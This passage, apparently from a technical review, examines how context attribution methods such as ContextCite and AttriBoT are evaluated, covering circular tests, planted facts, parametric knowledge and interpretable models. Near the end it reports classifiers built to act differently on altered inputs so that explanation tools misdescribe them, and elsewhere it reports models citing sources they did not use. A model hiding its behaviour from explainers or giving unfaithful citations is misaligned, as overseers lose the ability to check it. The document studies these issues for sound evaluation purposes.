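| Qwen3 32B, HotpotQA | 0.77, 0.75 | 26.5, 27.0 | 40.1, 38.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.85, 0.84 | 55.9, 64.0 | 163.6, 168.6 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS in every row, although its lead over AttriBoT on Qwen3 32B was at most 0.02. TracLLM had LDS values between 0.64 and 0.82, and TokenShapley between 0.11 and 0.56. For the top-k drop, three datasets and three values of k gave nine comparisons per model. ContextCite led all nine on Llama 3 8B, but AttriBoT led eight on Qwen3 8B and five on Qwen3 32B.

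Some of these drops look wrong. No ranking can beat exact leave-one-out at k = 1, and the paper's appendix defines AttriBoT's score as the plain leave-one-out difference. Yet on TyDi QA with Llama 3 8B, removing ContextCite's top source caused a drop of 64.2, while removing AttriBoT's caused a drop of only 38.9. ContextCite's drops are also about the same for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, while AttriBoT's top-1 drops are two to four times as large for Qwen3 8B. Perhaps Trinh and colleagues ran the methods on different examples or responses, or used shortcuts that made AttriBoT less accurate on Llama. These drops are therefore weak evidence of which method ranks sources better. Using different examples for each method would distort LDS less, because LDS compares only the order of ablations within one example.

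Their additional results, on Natural Questions and on a set of Bing queries called MS MARCO, are more consistent. In all six combinations of the three models and two datasets, AttriBoT had a slightly larger drop than ContextCite at k = 1, and ContextCite had a larger one at k = 3 and k = 5. With Llama 3 8B on MS MARCO, for example, the drop at k = 1 was 49.9 for AttriBoT and 47.5 for ContextCite, and at k = 5 it was 96.3 for AttriBoT and 103.0 for ContextCite. The bridge example has the same pattern, because removing sources one at a time can't show which ones matter together.

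### Circular tests

Leave-one-out scores highest at k = 1 by definition, so that result is not evidence that it explains the model better. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) made this objection to deletion tests in general. A test that deletes the top-ranked words is itself an attribution method for groups of words, and for a single word it is the same as leave-one-out. On this view, the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not how faithful either one is. The result also depends on whether the tester masks the words or changes the text in some other way.

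LDS gives ContextCite a similar advantage because it tests predictions for random ablations, which ContextCite is also fitted on. Trinh and colleagues note that such tests tend to favor methods built on the same kind of ablation. They also tried measures based on whether the model answers correctly, and under those measures a different method came first on the two Qwen models.

Another circular test checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the full input and an empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods designed to have this property, such as Shapley values, pass trivially.

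Circular tests still provide some information. LDS uses new ablations, so a method can't score well by memorizing the ones used for the fit. An LDS of 0.97 means that the scores order those new ablations almost perfectly. That is direct evidence for a user who wants to know how deleting text would change the probability of a statement. It is much weaker evidence for preferring ContextCite to a method designed to answer a different question. A fairer comparison would use ablations that match neither method, such as removing a random tenth of the sources.

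### Unequal amounts of text

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected words as equally important, because each word is either kept or removed entirely. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) argues that this is a flaw, since a faithful explanation should also get the relative importance of the words right. *Soft* versions of the tests therefore use the scores as probabilities. If a word has a score of 0.9, the soft sufficiency test keeps it in 90% of trials and blanks out its embedding in the rest. The soft comprehensiveness test keeps the word in 10% of trials and blanks out its embedding in the other 90%.

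This introduces another problem, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) demonstrated. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original even if the ranking is poor. With Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the method. Random scores kept 80 and came second on soft sufficiency, with 0.132. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, did better, with 0.138. No other method scored above 0.089.

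Their correction raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(s₁^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first keeps 1.26 words on average and the second 1.8. With π = 0.6, the first method's α is 0.5, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The second method's scores already average 0.6, so its α is 1. The two methods now get the same result, as they should, because they differed only in how they scaled the scores.

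After this correction, random scores ranked last on soft sufficiency when averaged over five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, but on soft comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods, including attention. Huang and Chan also found that on sentiment classification, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words.

Huang and Chan did not test ContextCite, but the top-k drop has the same weakness because it counts sources rather than words. Removing five long sentences deletes far more text than removing five headings, so a method can score well by favoring long sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this in their MExGen tests by removing a fixed share of the tokens. A tester could also compare each drop with the drops from randomly chosen sources of about the same total length. Long responses can also dominate an average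 over many examples unless the tester uses drops per token.

### Models that ignore the input or react to odd text

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for language models. The paper is about models' explanations of their own answers, but most of its objections also apply to context attribution.

One objection to this test is that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model may still predict a sentiment after all the words that express one are deleted. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that if removing the words an explanation credits changes nothing, the result can count against the explanation rather than the test. In context attribution, though, if the model doesn't need any of the documents, every method will have a small top-k drop, and the test can't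 distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

They also point out that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behavior, such as a refusal. If deleting a sentence has this effect, the removal test makes that sentence look crucial even if it contained no evidence.

The remaining objection, that a model can give different outputs for the same input, matters less here. ContextCite, LDS and the top-k drop all measure the probability of a fixed response, so they don't depend on which words the model generates in a new run.

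An experiment on images supports the concern about unnatural inputs. *AttributionLab* (2023) used a controlled setting designed so that the pixels that matter were known. It ranked attribution methods against this ground truth, then ranked them again by changing pixels and measuring the network's output. The two rankings agreed substantially less when the changed images were unlike any in the network's training data. Language models are trained on far more varied inputs, including fragments, so the effect may be smaller for them.

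### Tests with known answers

A tester can also build contexts where the locations of the answers are known in advance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, using questions that have several correct answers. Each context had two necessary documents, each containing a different correct answer, and other documents as padding. The researchers scored how well each method ranked the necessary documents above the padding, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

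The results depended heavily on the padding. When it came from unrelated questions, a standard word search (BM25) and embedding similarity scored almost 1 in contexts of 24 documents, and leave-one-out scored 0.829. When the padding was about the same question but contained no answer, BM25 scored 0.444 and embedding similarity 0.484 in contexts of three documents. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three of these documents and 0.824 with 24. A benchmark with easy distractors can therefore give a high score to a method that only detects the topic.

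ContextCite took part in a harder test, in which some of the padding repeated the answers. The measure was the share of the designed answers that the top-ranked documents contained between them. Over 1,200 test conditions, the methods improved on a random ranking by these amounts:

| Method | Gain over a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, deleting the document | +0.144 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing it with neutral text of the same length | +0.134 |
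| ContextCite | +0.105 |
| Word search (BM25) | −0.014 |

ContextCite did clearly better than chance but worse than leave-one-out. The bridge example suggests why. A linear fit can give its top two places to two copies of one answer and miss the other answer, while this measure rewards finding one copy of each. ContextCite might have come first on a test that rewarded finding every copy. Deletion and replacement gave similar results, which suggests that the shift in position caused by deletion doesn't explain leave-one-out's success.

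This benchmark avoids the circularity of LDS, but its labels may not match what the model relied on. The researchers counted a document as necessary if it contained a correct answer that the other necessary document lacked. The questions are about real facts, so a model may have known some answers already, and a low score for a necessary document could then be accurate. Conversely, when the models wrote their own answers, up to 37% of the passages without a correct answer scored above a threshold meant to exclude nearly all irrelevant text. With a fixed response, the rate fell to about the intended level. Liu, Wang and colleagues note that the high-scoring passages may have shaped the answers the models wrote.

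### Which tests to run together

Because each test has a different weakness, a careful user should run several on the same answer:

1. Remove the whole context. If the statement stays almost as probable, the remaining tests can't show whether the ranking is good.
2. Remove the top one, three and five sources, and compare each drop with the drops from five random sets of sources of about the same total length.
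3. Keep only the top one, three and five sources, and measure how much of the original probability remains.
4. Compute LDS on 20 new ablations that remove half of the sources, and on another 20 that remove about a tenth.
5. Remove the top five sources and let the model write a new answer. This shows whether it changes the fact, rewords it or refuses to answer.

This takes a little over 60 runs, about twice as many as ContextCite with 32 ablations, so it makes more sense for an important answer or a sample of answers than for every response.

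The second and third tests are most informative together. If removing the top sources lowers the probability much more than removing random text does, and keeping only those sources preserves most of it, the model needed them and little else. If keeping only them preserves most of the probability but removing them changes it little, the model can get the same information from another passage or from its training. If removing them causes a large drop but keeping only them doesn't preserve most of the probability, the model also needed something the ranking missed, such as sentence C in the bridge example.

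Scores that pass all five tests reliably describe how deleting text affects the probability that this model makes this statement. Models with different internal computations could respond to deletions in the same way, so the tests can't show how the model used the sources.

Someone choosing between attribution methods should also test them on planted facts, by inserting an invented fact into real documents, surrounding it with passages on the same topic, and asking the model about it. The model can't have learned the fact in training, so if it answers correctly, a good method should rank the planted sentence first. Planting the fact twice in some of the documents would show how each method handles copies.

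## When the model already knows the answer

Unlike a planted fact, the answer to a real question is often in the model's training data. Language models learn from encyclopedias, news and manuals, and search tools then retrieve much of the same material for them. A model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can state without the context, therefore often overlaps with the retrieved documents, which makes a low attribution score ambiguous.

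### One sentence, two scores

Suppose the context contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and the user asks when the tower opened. A second context has the same sentence about the Varnholt Tower, which we have made up. The model answers "1889" both times, with these probabilities:

| | Eiffel Tower | Varnholt Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1889" with the sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
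| Probability without the sentence | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Drop in log-probability | 0.03 | 4.58 |
| Drop in logit | 0.95 | 8.49 |

The sentence supports the answer equally well in both cases, but its log-probability score is near zero for the familiar tower. An irrelevant sentence about the Eiffel Tower's paint could get the same score. ContextCite uses logits, which magnify differences between probabilities near certainty, so the familiar case looks less extreme, but the gap between the towers is still large.

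A low score can also mean that another passage repeats the fact. Removing the whole context distinguishes this case from prior knowledge. If the model relied on a repeated passage, the probability of the answer drops sharply when every copy is removed, whereas in the Eiffel Tower example it stays at 0.95.

Even then, we know only that the model could have answered from memory. The sentence was in the prompt when the model wrote its answer, and the model may have copied the year from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if a model relies on what it learned in training, context attribution will credit no part of the context. But a method can also credit nothing when the model read the answer in the documents, so a lack of credit doesn't show that the model answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a supporting source can get a low score and that users may find this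 unintuitive.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh and colleagues distinguish what a passage's text contributes from what the knowledge it carries contributes. Their example is a documentation page that correctly says the command df.append() works in version 1 of the Python library pandas. If the model already knows this, deleting the page changes little, so the page gets a low score. A system that discards low-scoring text would then throw away the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

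### Adding the knowledge by fine-tuning

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell which facts a model has already seen. Trinh and colleagues therefore added knowledge themselves by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity text. They compared each model's attribution scores before and after fine-tuning.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Each question comes with six passages, three from the fine-tuning text and three from held-out text. GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance and joined the chosen ones into a single document, separated by markers. Without any documents, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

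The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, as the tower example would suggest. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, probably because it compares the model's internal representations instead of measuring the probability of the answer.

Trinh and colleagues propose four metrics. The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) uses the model before fine-tuning and asks whether the k highest-scoring passages help it answer correctly:

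gain = accuracy with all passages − accuracy with none

utility = (accuracy with only the top k − accuracy with none) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top k) / gain

BCS = √(utility × removal impact)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 40% with no passages, 60% with all six, 55% with only the top two and 50% without the top two. All six passages add 20 points. The top two alone add 15, so utility is 15/20 = 0.75. Removing them loses 10, so removal impact is 10/20 = 0.5. BCS is 0.61. Utility and removal impact resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they are based on the number of correct answers rather than on probabilities.

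*Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares the passage rankings from before and after fine-tuning. It averages the share of passages that the two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with weights that halve at each step. The *attribution preservation score* (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method scores well only if both are high. *Source separation precision* (SSP) is the share of passages that the method correctly identifies as coming from the fine-tuning text or the held-back text.

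CAC ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods and three models. This is low, since two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.31 on average. ContextCite scored 0.42 on Llama 3 8B, 0.39 on Qwen3 8B and 0.56 on Qwen3 32B.

Low agreement is less clearly a fault. Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage which contributes to an answer should keep its rank even if the model could answer without it. But a score that measures how much the answer depends on a passage should fall in that case. If all six scores fall close to zero, small fluctuations determine their order. The study also lacks a control in which each method scores the same model twice, so for ContextCite we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from new random ablations.

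### Telling the two origins apart

None of the four methods labels the origin of a passage, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new information from the context if it receives at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth for six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depends on how well the model can produce the response without any context.

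With equal numbers of passages from each origin, guessing gives an SSP of 0.5. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. The scores did no better when the researchers varied the cutoff in the rules, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the weak results.

However, the choice of questions made this result very likely. SSP includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no documents. The model doesn't need any of the six passages to answer them, so an accurate removal score should be low for every passage. The near-chance result is good evidence that users can't tell where a passage came from by its score, but it isn't evidence that the scores measure the effect of removal incorrectly.

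The accuracy ratios also seem to come from very few questions. Trinh and colleagues don't state the number, but every utility and removal impact for Llama 3 8B, apart from TokenShapley's, is a multiple of one eighth. The ratios for Qwen3 8B fit multiples of 1/43. This suggests the six passages helped Llama answer only about eight more questions, and Qwen about 43 more. One question would then change a Llama ratio by 0.125.

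Such ratios are unstable. For Llama 3 8B, removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the gain, while removing its top two eliminated only 38%. If the gain was eight questions, the losses were six and three questions. TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons, but the three comparisons on Llama 3 8B are weak evidence of which method is best.

### Replacing a value

When a passage is deleted, the model can still answer from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test which source the model uses by making the passages contradict its memory. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false value, and ask the question again. They label the claim contextual if the model gives the false value and parametric if it repeats the original. They discard cases in which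 the answer contains neither.

In one example, the edited passages give 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire. Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037, and it cited two of the passages. When the researchers changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967.

Abbas and colleagues tested six models on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need answers of several sentences. Each question came with five retrieved passages.

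| Model | Claims labeled | Parametric claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 38 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 35 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 56 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 70 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models generally relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so training matters too. Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in today's much larger models.

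The rates also depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible claims. The smallest edits are probably the best guide to ordinary use. The share also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

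In about a quarter of all its cases, Qwen2.5-14B output the false value but also gave the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the false value. Excluding these answers, the model's parametric share would be 20.0%.

### The passage titles

In the first version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the procedure counted the answer as coming from memory.

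Human annotators exposed the error when they judged the cases without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of the titles. Depending on the model and dataset, 31% to 95% of the supposedly parametric cases still had the true value visible in a title or the question. The researchers then edited the titles too and dropped cases whose question contained the value. The share of cases labeled parametric fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

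After the correction, three new annotators checked 120 answers by Qwen2.5-14B. Their majority vote matched 82.8% of the procedure's labels. In most of the remaining disagreements, the procedure labeled the answer contextual and the annotators labeled it parametric, often because the model had repeated the false value while objecting to it.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, a much higher figure. They call the problem *post-rationalization*, meaning that a model cites a document that agrees with the answer it already had. They took a statement the model had already written, inserted it into a passage that otherwise gave no evidence for it, and checked whether the model cited that passage. According to Abbas and colleagues, the 57% comes from a condition designed to provoke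 the behavior, so it isn't an estimate of how often the behavior normally occurs.

Citations in the answer did not show which claims were parametric either. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of parametric claims carried a citation, about the same as for contextual claims. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) offer an explanation in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. They studied the internals of one eight-billion-parameter model and found that it can choose its citation by a shallow heuristic that runs alongside the process producing the answer.

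### How well the scores separate the two kinds of claim

Abbas and colleagues used their labels to test whether attribution methods can distinguish parametric claims from contextual ones. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen parametric claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen contextual claim. A perfect method gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5 on average. Suppose two parametric claims have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three contextual claims have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The parametric claim has the higher score in five of the six parametric-contextual pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

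| What the method compares | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty at the disputed token, with and without the passages | 0.779 | 0.788 |
| The full set of token probabilities at the same place, with and without the passages | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| Predictability of the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.619 | 0.699 |
| Leave-one-out, using the largest drop for any passage | 0.541 | 0.613 |
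| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to a separate classifier | 0.526 | 0.514 |
| ContextCite with 64 ablations | 0.507 | not tested |

ContextCite did no better than chance. Because Qwen2.5-7B had only 35 parametric claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.413 to 0.605, so a weak signal is still possible. Small samples also affect the averages. The uncertainty method's highest value, 0.877, comes from the smallest model, which had only six parametric claims. Without that model, the method's mean falls from 0.79 to 0.77.

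Looking at the disputed token helps because most words in a sentence don't depend on the fact in question. In "The Seljuk Empire began in 1037", the uncertainty about the year is informative, but averaging over the whole sentence dilutes it. The experiment had an advantage because the researchers knew which value they had replaced. When they instead scanned every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the method's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

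*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) also used contexts that contradict the model's memory, and tested five models with up to seven billion parameters. One of its methods replaced each token in turn with padding and measured the change in the answer's logit. In half of the combinations of model and dataset, the five highest scores removed about 20% of the uncertainty about whether an answer came from context or memory, though the results varied widely. The best method overall used the attention head most responsible for the answer, and removed about 16.5% in this test. The paper didn't test ContextCite, but its results make it less likely that ContextCite's failure on Qwen2.5-7B was due to chance.

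### Knowing and using

The best signals in the comparison don't directly detect the use of memory either. Abbas and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty at the disputed token was uninformative when the passages were in the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.501 on Qwen2.5-7B. Uncertainty without the passages gave 0.778 on its own, practically the same as comparing uncertainty with and without them. The useful information is therefore how certain the model is of the value without the passages.

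For Qwen2.5-7B, they divided the claims by whether the model could produce the value with no passages:

| | Kept its original value | Followed the edited passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could produce the value alone | 29 | 191 | 220 |
| Could not | 6 | 199 | 205 |

The model was more than four times as likely to make a parametric claim when it already knew the value (13.2% against 2.9%). But even then, it followed the passages 87% of the time. A detector that flagged every claim the model already knew would catch 29 of the 35 parametric claims and wrongly flag 191 others. Among the known claims alone, the AUROC of the uncertainty signal fell to 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the signal measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

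This also limits the detector's practical use. At most 45% of the flags were correct on any model, no matter how few claims the researchers flagged. If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed parametric claim, flagging makes matters worse. Flagging can still be worthwhile if missing a parametric claim is several times as harmful.

The table also helps explain ContextCite's result. Suppose a model learned two dates in training, and removing the passages lowers the probability of each from 0.97 to 0.90. When we instead change the dates in the passages, the model gives one of the false dates but keeps the correct date for the other claim. The two claims have the same removal scores but different labels, because the labels depend on how the model responds when a source contradicts what it learned, which removing the source doesn't test.

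Replacing the year in the passage with a false one can also mislead. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have taken the year from the original passage and still reject the false one. A model that adopts the false year may have answered from memory when the passage agreed with it. When context and memory agree, neither experiment directly shows which one produced the answer.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to answer this with *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. They trained the probes to distinguish two kinds of prompt, each with only one possible source for the name. In one kind, the model knew a name that they had deleted from the passage. In the other, the passage contained a name that the model didn't know. The probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 on three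 models with seven or eight billion parameters.

When both the context and memory were sufficient, the probe labeled 87.1% of answers contextual. That is close to the 87% of known claims for which Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages, although the experiments are very different. If both figures are roughly right, models usually follow a relevant passage even when they don't need it, and anyone who takes a near-zero ablation score as a sign that the model answered from memory will usually be wrong.

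The probe's label is still an inference in these cases, because Brink and colleagues had no independent way to check it. Classifiers given only the prompt text also reached F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the probe's success. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cautions more generally that an internal representation can predict whether a model will follow the context or its memory without playing any part in the choice.

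### The question that a zero score answers

Ablation correctly gives the Eiffel Tower sentence a near-zero score, because this model would very probably still answer "1889" if someone deleted the sentence. A publisher needs to know this before withdrawing an article, and a developer needs to know it before shortening a prompt. The experiments with known facts don't show that ContextCite misestimates the effect of a deletion.

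It is a mistake to read the ContextCite score as a measure of where a claim came from or whether a passage supports it. Trinh and colleagues want a score that stays high when a passage contains the right knowledge, whether or not the model needs it. That is reasonable, but it is closer to corroborative attribution, which a reader can check by comparing the source sentence with the claim. Changing ContextCite to reward such passages would make it worse at predicting the effects of removing passages.

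If a company switches to a model that has learned more, a sentence's high score may fall to nearly zero, so the old scores are a poor guide to which documents the new model needs.

Sometimes a sentence that clearly supports the answer scores near zero, and the answer stays probable with no documents. In that case, a user can change the fact slightly in every passage and title, for example from 1889 to 1886, and generate a new answer. If the new answer is "1886", the documents override the model's memory on this point. If it is still "1889", correcting an error in the documents might not correct the answer.

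The edit works best for claims with a specific value to replace. Abbas and colleagues found a suitable number in about 70% of the ASQA answers, but in only 16.5% of those in ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for long explanations.

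## Whether the scores describe the model's computation

Changing a year in the documents shows which source prevails when they contradict what the model learned. It doesn't show how the model produced its answer from the original documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues look for the text that led a model to its statement, but "led" can mean several things. Someone who sees a high score for a sentence might conclude any of the following:

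- The *prediction claim*: the scores, added up, predict how probable the statement will be in new ablations.
- The *causal claim*: deleting this sentence from the full context makes the statement less probable.
- The *processing claim*: when the model wrote the statement from the full context, it drew on this sentence as much as the score indicates.

Held-out ablations test the prediction claim, and a single deletion from the full context tests the causal claim. One of these claims can be true without the other. When two sentences repeat a fact, as in the earlier example, a linear fit gives both positive scores and still explains most of the variance, but deleting either one alone from the full context changes nothing. Neither test checks the processing claim, because both measure only the model's output.

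### Identical outputs from different steps

Suppose sentences A and B both state that a bridge opened in 1932. One program, A-first, takes the date from A and uses B only if A is missing. Another program, B-first, does the reverse. Both give "1932" a logit of 2 if they find a date and −4 if they don't.

| Sentences kept | Logit from either program | A-first takes the date from | B-first takes the date from |
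|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | A | B |
| Only A | 2 | A | A |
| Only B | 2 | B | B |
| Neither | −4 | – | – |

With v = 1 for a sentence that is present and 0 for one that is missing, the programs find a date when these expressions equal 1:

A-first: v_A + (1 − v_A) · v_B

B-first: v_B + (1 − v_B) · v_A

Both expressions expand to v_A + v_B − v_A · v_B, so the two programs give the same output on every ablation. Any method that works from ablation outputs must therefore give both programs the same scores. As before, leave-one-out gives both sentences 0, a linear fit gives both 3, and an interaction term reveals the repetition. None of these results shows that A-first used only A and B-first used only B. Running more ablations wouldn't help, because the table already includes every possible one.

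Editing the text would distinguish these two programs. If A gave the date as 1950, A-first would answer "1950" and B-first would answer "1932". But a third program could read both dates every time and then discard B's whenever A is present. It would give the same answer as A-first after every edit or deletion, so telling them apart would require examining their internal steps.

Philosophers call this *preemption*: one cause produces the effect, but another would have produced it without the first. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a small programming language for causal diagrams, gives an example in which a general's order makes a private act, but a major's order would have made him act anyway. The paper notes that two functions can be equivalent and still have different causes.

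Real networks have such backups too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) cites "backup heads", attention heads that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally do the same job. It also notes that engineers can often prune a network without much loss, which suggests that many parts duplicate each other. So looking inside the model doesn't automatically solve the problem, because disabling a head may leave the output unchanged even though the model was using that head.

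### Agreement and validity

One response is that the difference between A-first and B-first doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict what the model will do after a deletion. On this behavioral view, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts the results of interventions, and ContextCite can meet that standard without knowledge of the model's internals.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Guide Labs add a requirement. They define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, with two conditions:

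- *Agreement*: the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within ξ. If Δℓ is the measured change in the output logit and Δℓ̂ is the change calculated from the scores alone, then |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ.
- *Validity*: the interventions are of a kind that training prepared the model to handle.

Agreement within a tolerance is a stricter check than a rank correlation. The surrogate's errors on the four held-out ablations in the earlier ContextCite example were 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. It would pass with a tolerance of 1 but fail with a tolerance of 0.5, despite its R² of 0.91.

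Validity is harder to judge for context ablation. Madsen and colleagues regard the usual perturbation methods as invalid because ordinary next-token training doesn't normally include inputs with parts removed. This seems too strict for sentence deletion. Training data contain plenty of excerpts and badly copied web pages, and an article with one sentence missing usually still reads like an article. The case is more doubtful when a random half of the sentences are missing.

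Even an explanation that meets both conditions may not settle the processing claim. If we trained A-first and B-first on every combination of missing sentences, a surrogate with an interaction term would satisfy agreement and validity for both. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee covers particular questions about a model, not every neuron and attention head.

### A model trained on missing text

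To meet the validity condition, Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the words and the model has to restore them, so it learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position". When they trained the model to follow instructions, they kept masking the user's text as well as the answer, so that masked documents would remain familiar to the model.

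They define a token's input score as the drop in the output logit when the mask replaces it, which is leave-one-out with a trained placeholder. In practice, they calculate the scores with Integrated Gradients:

score(i) = (1/S) · Σ (eᵢ − m) · ∇ℓ(m + (s/S) · (eᵢ − m))

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, m is the mask's embedding, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the output logit, and the sum runs over S steps from the mask to the token. Training either masks a word or leaves it alone, so the model is never trained on an embedding between the two. Madsen and colleagues' statement that the model was trained on the states along this path therefore appears to be true only of the path's ends.

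Steerling-8B also has a layer that represents the model's internal state as a sum of concepts, more than 33,000 of which have human-readable labels. Each output logit equals the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder. Deleting one concept's term from that sum changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount, so agreement holds with ξ = 0. This covers only the last step, from concepts to words, and not how the model got from a sentence in a document to the concepts.

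The four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report all assess concepts. After instruction training, for example, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of the logits, and a language model rated the match between the concepts' labels and their most associated words at 3.81 out of 5. These figures don't measure how well the input scores predict the effect of masking a word or sentence, which a user of context attribution would want to know.

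The model also performs worse than its better-known peers, averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks compared with 55.4% for Llama 3 8B. Much of that gap may come from its smaller training budget. In smaller experiments, adding the concept layer did not make the models scale much worse.

### Models that react differently to altered inputs

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows why validity matters. It presents classifiers built to behave one way on ordinary inputs and another way on inputs that looked altered. One classified criminal defendants purely by race when given ordinary records, but used an irrelevant feature when given altered ones. LIME probes a classifier with altered records, so it ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test data. SHAP ranked it first for 84% of them.

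LIME's surrogate correctly described how the classifier treated the altered records, but it was a mistake to assume that the classifier treated real people the same way. The prediction claim can therefore hold for the ablations while the causal and processing claims fail for the input the user cares about.

Slack and colleagues tested small classifiers for tabular data, not language models. But a language model can behave differently on odd text even if no dishonest developer designed it to, which is another reason to check the scores with a few deletions from the full context.

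The disguise works only if the classifier can recognize altered inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) describes a defense that detects the switch in behavior and corrects the explanations. The defense worked better for SHAP than for LIME, which the paper attributes to SHAP's more realistic alterations. This supports the idea behind the validity condition, that interventions are most trustworthy when the model can't distinguish them from normal use.

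### What a score can reveal about nearby behavior

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model responds to changes in that feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

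Two models with a single feature show the problem. In both, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness gives the feature the same score in both models, 1 − 0 = 1, even though a small increase in the feature near the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

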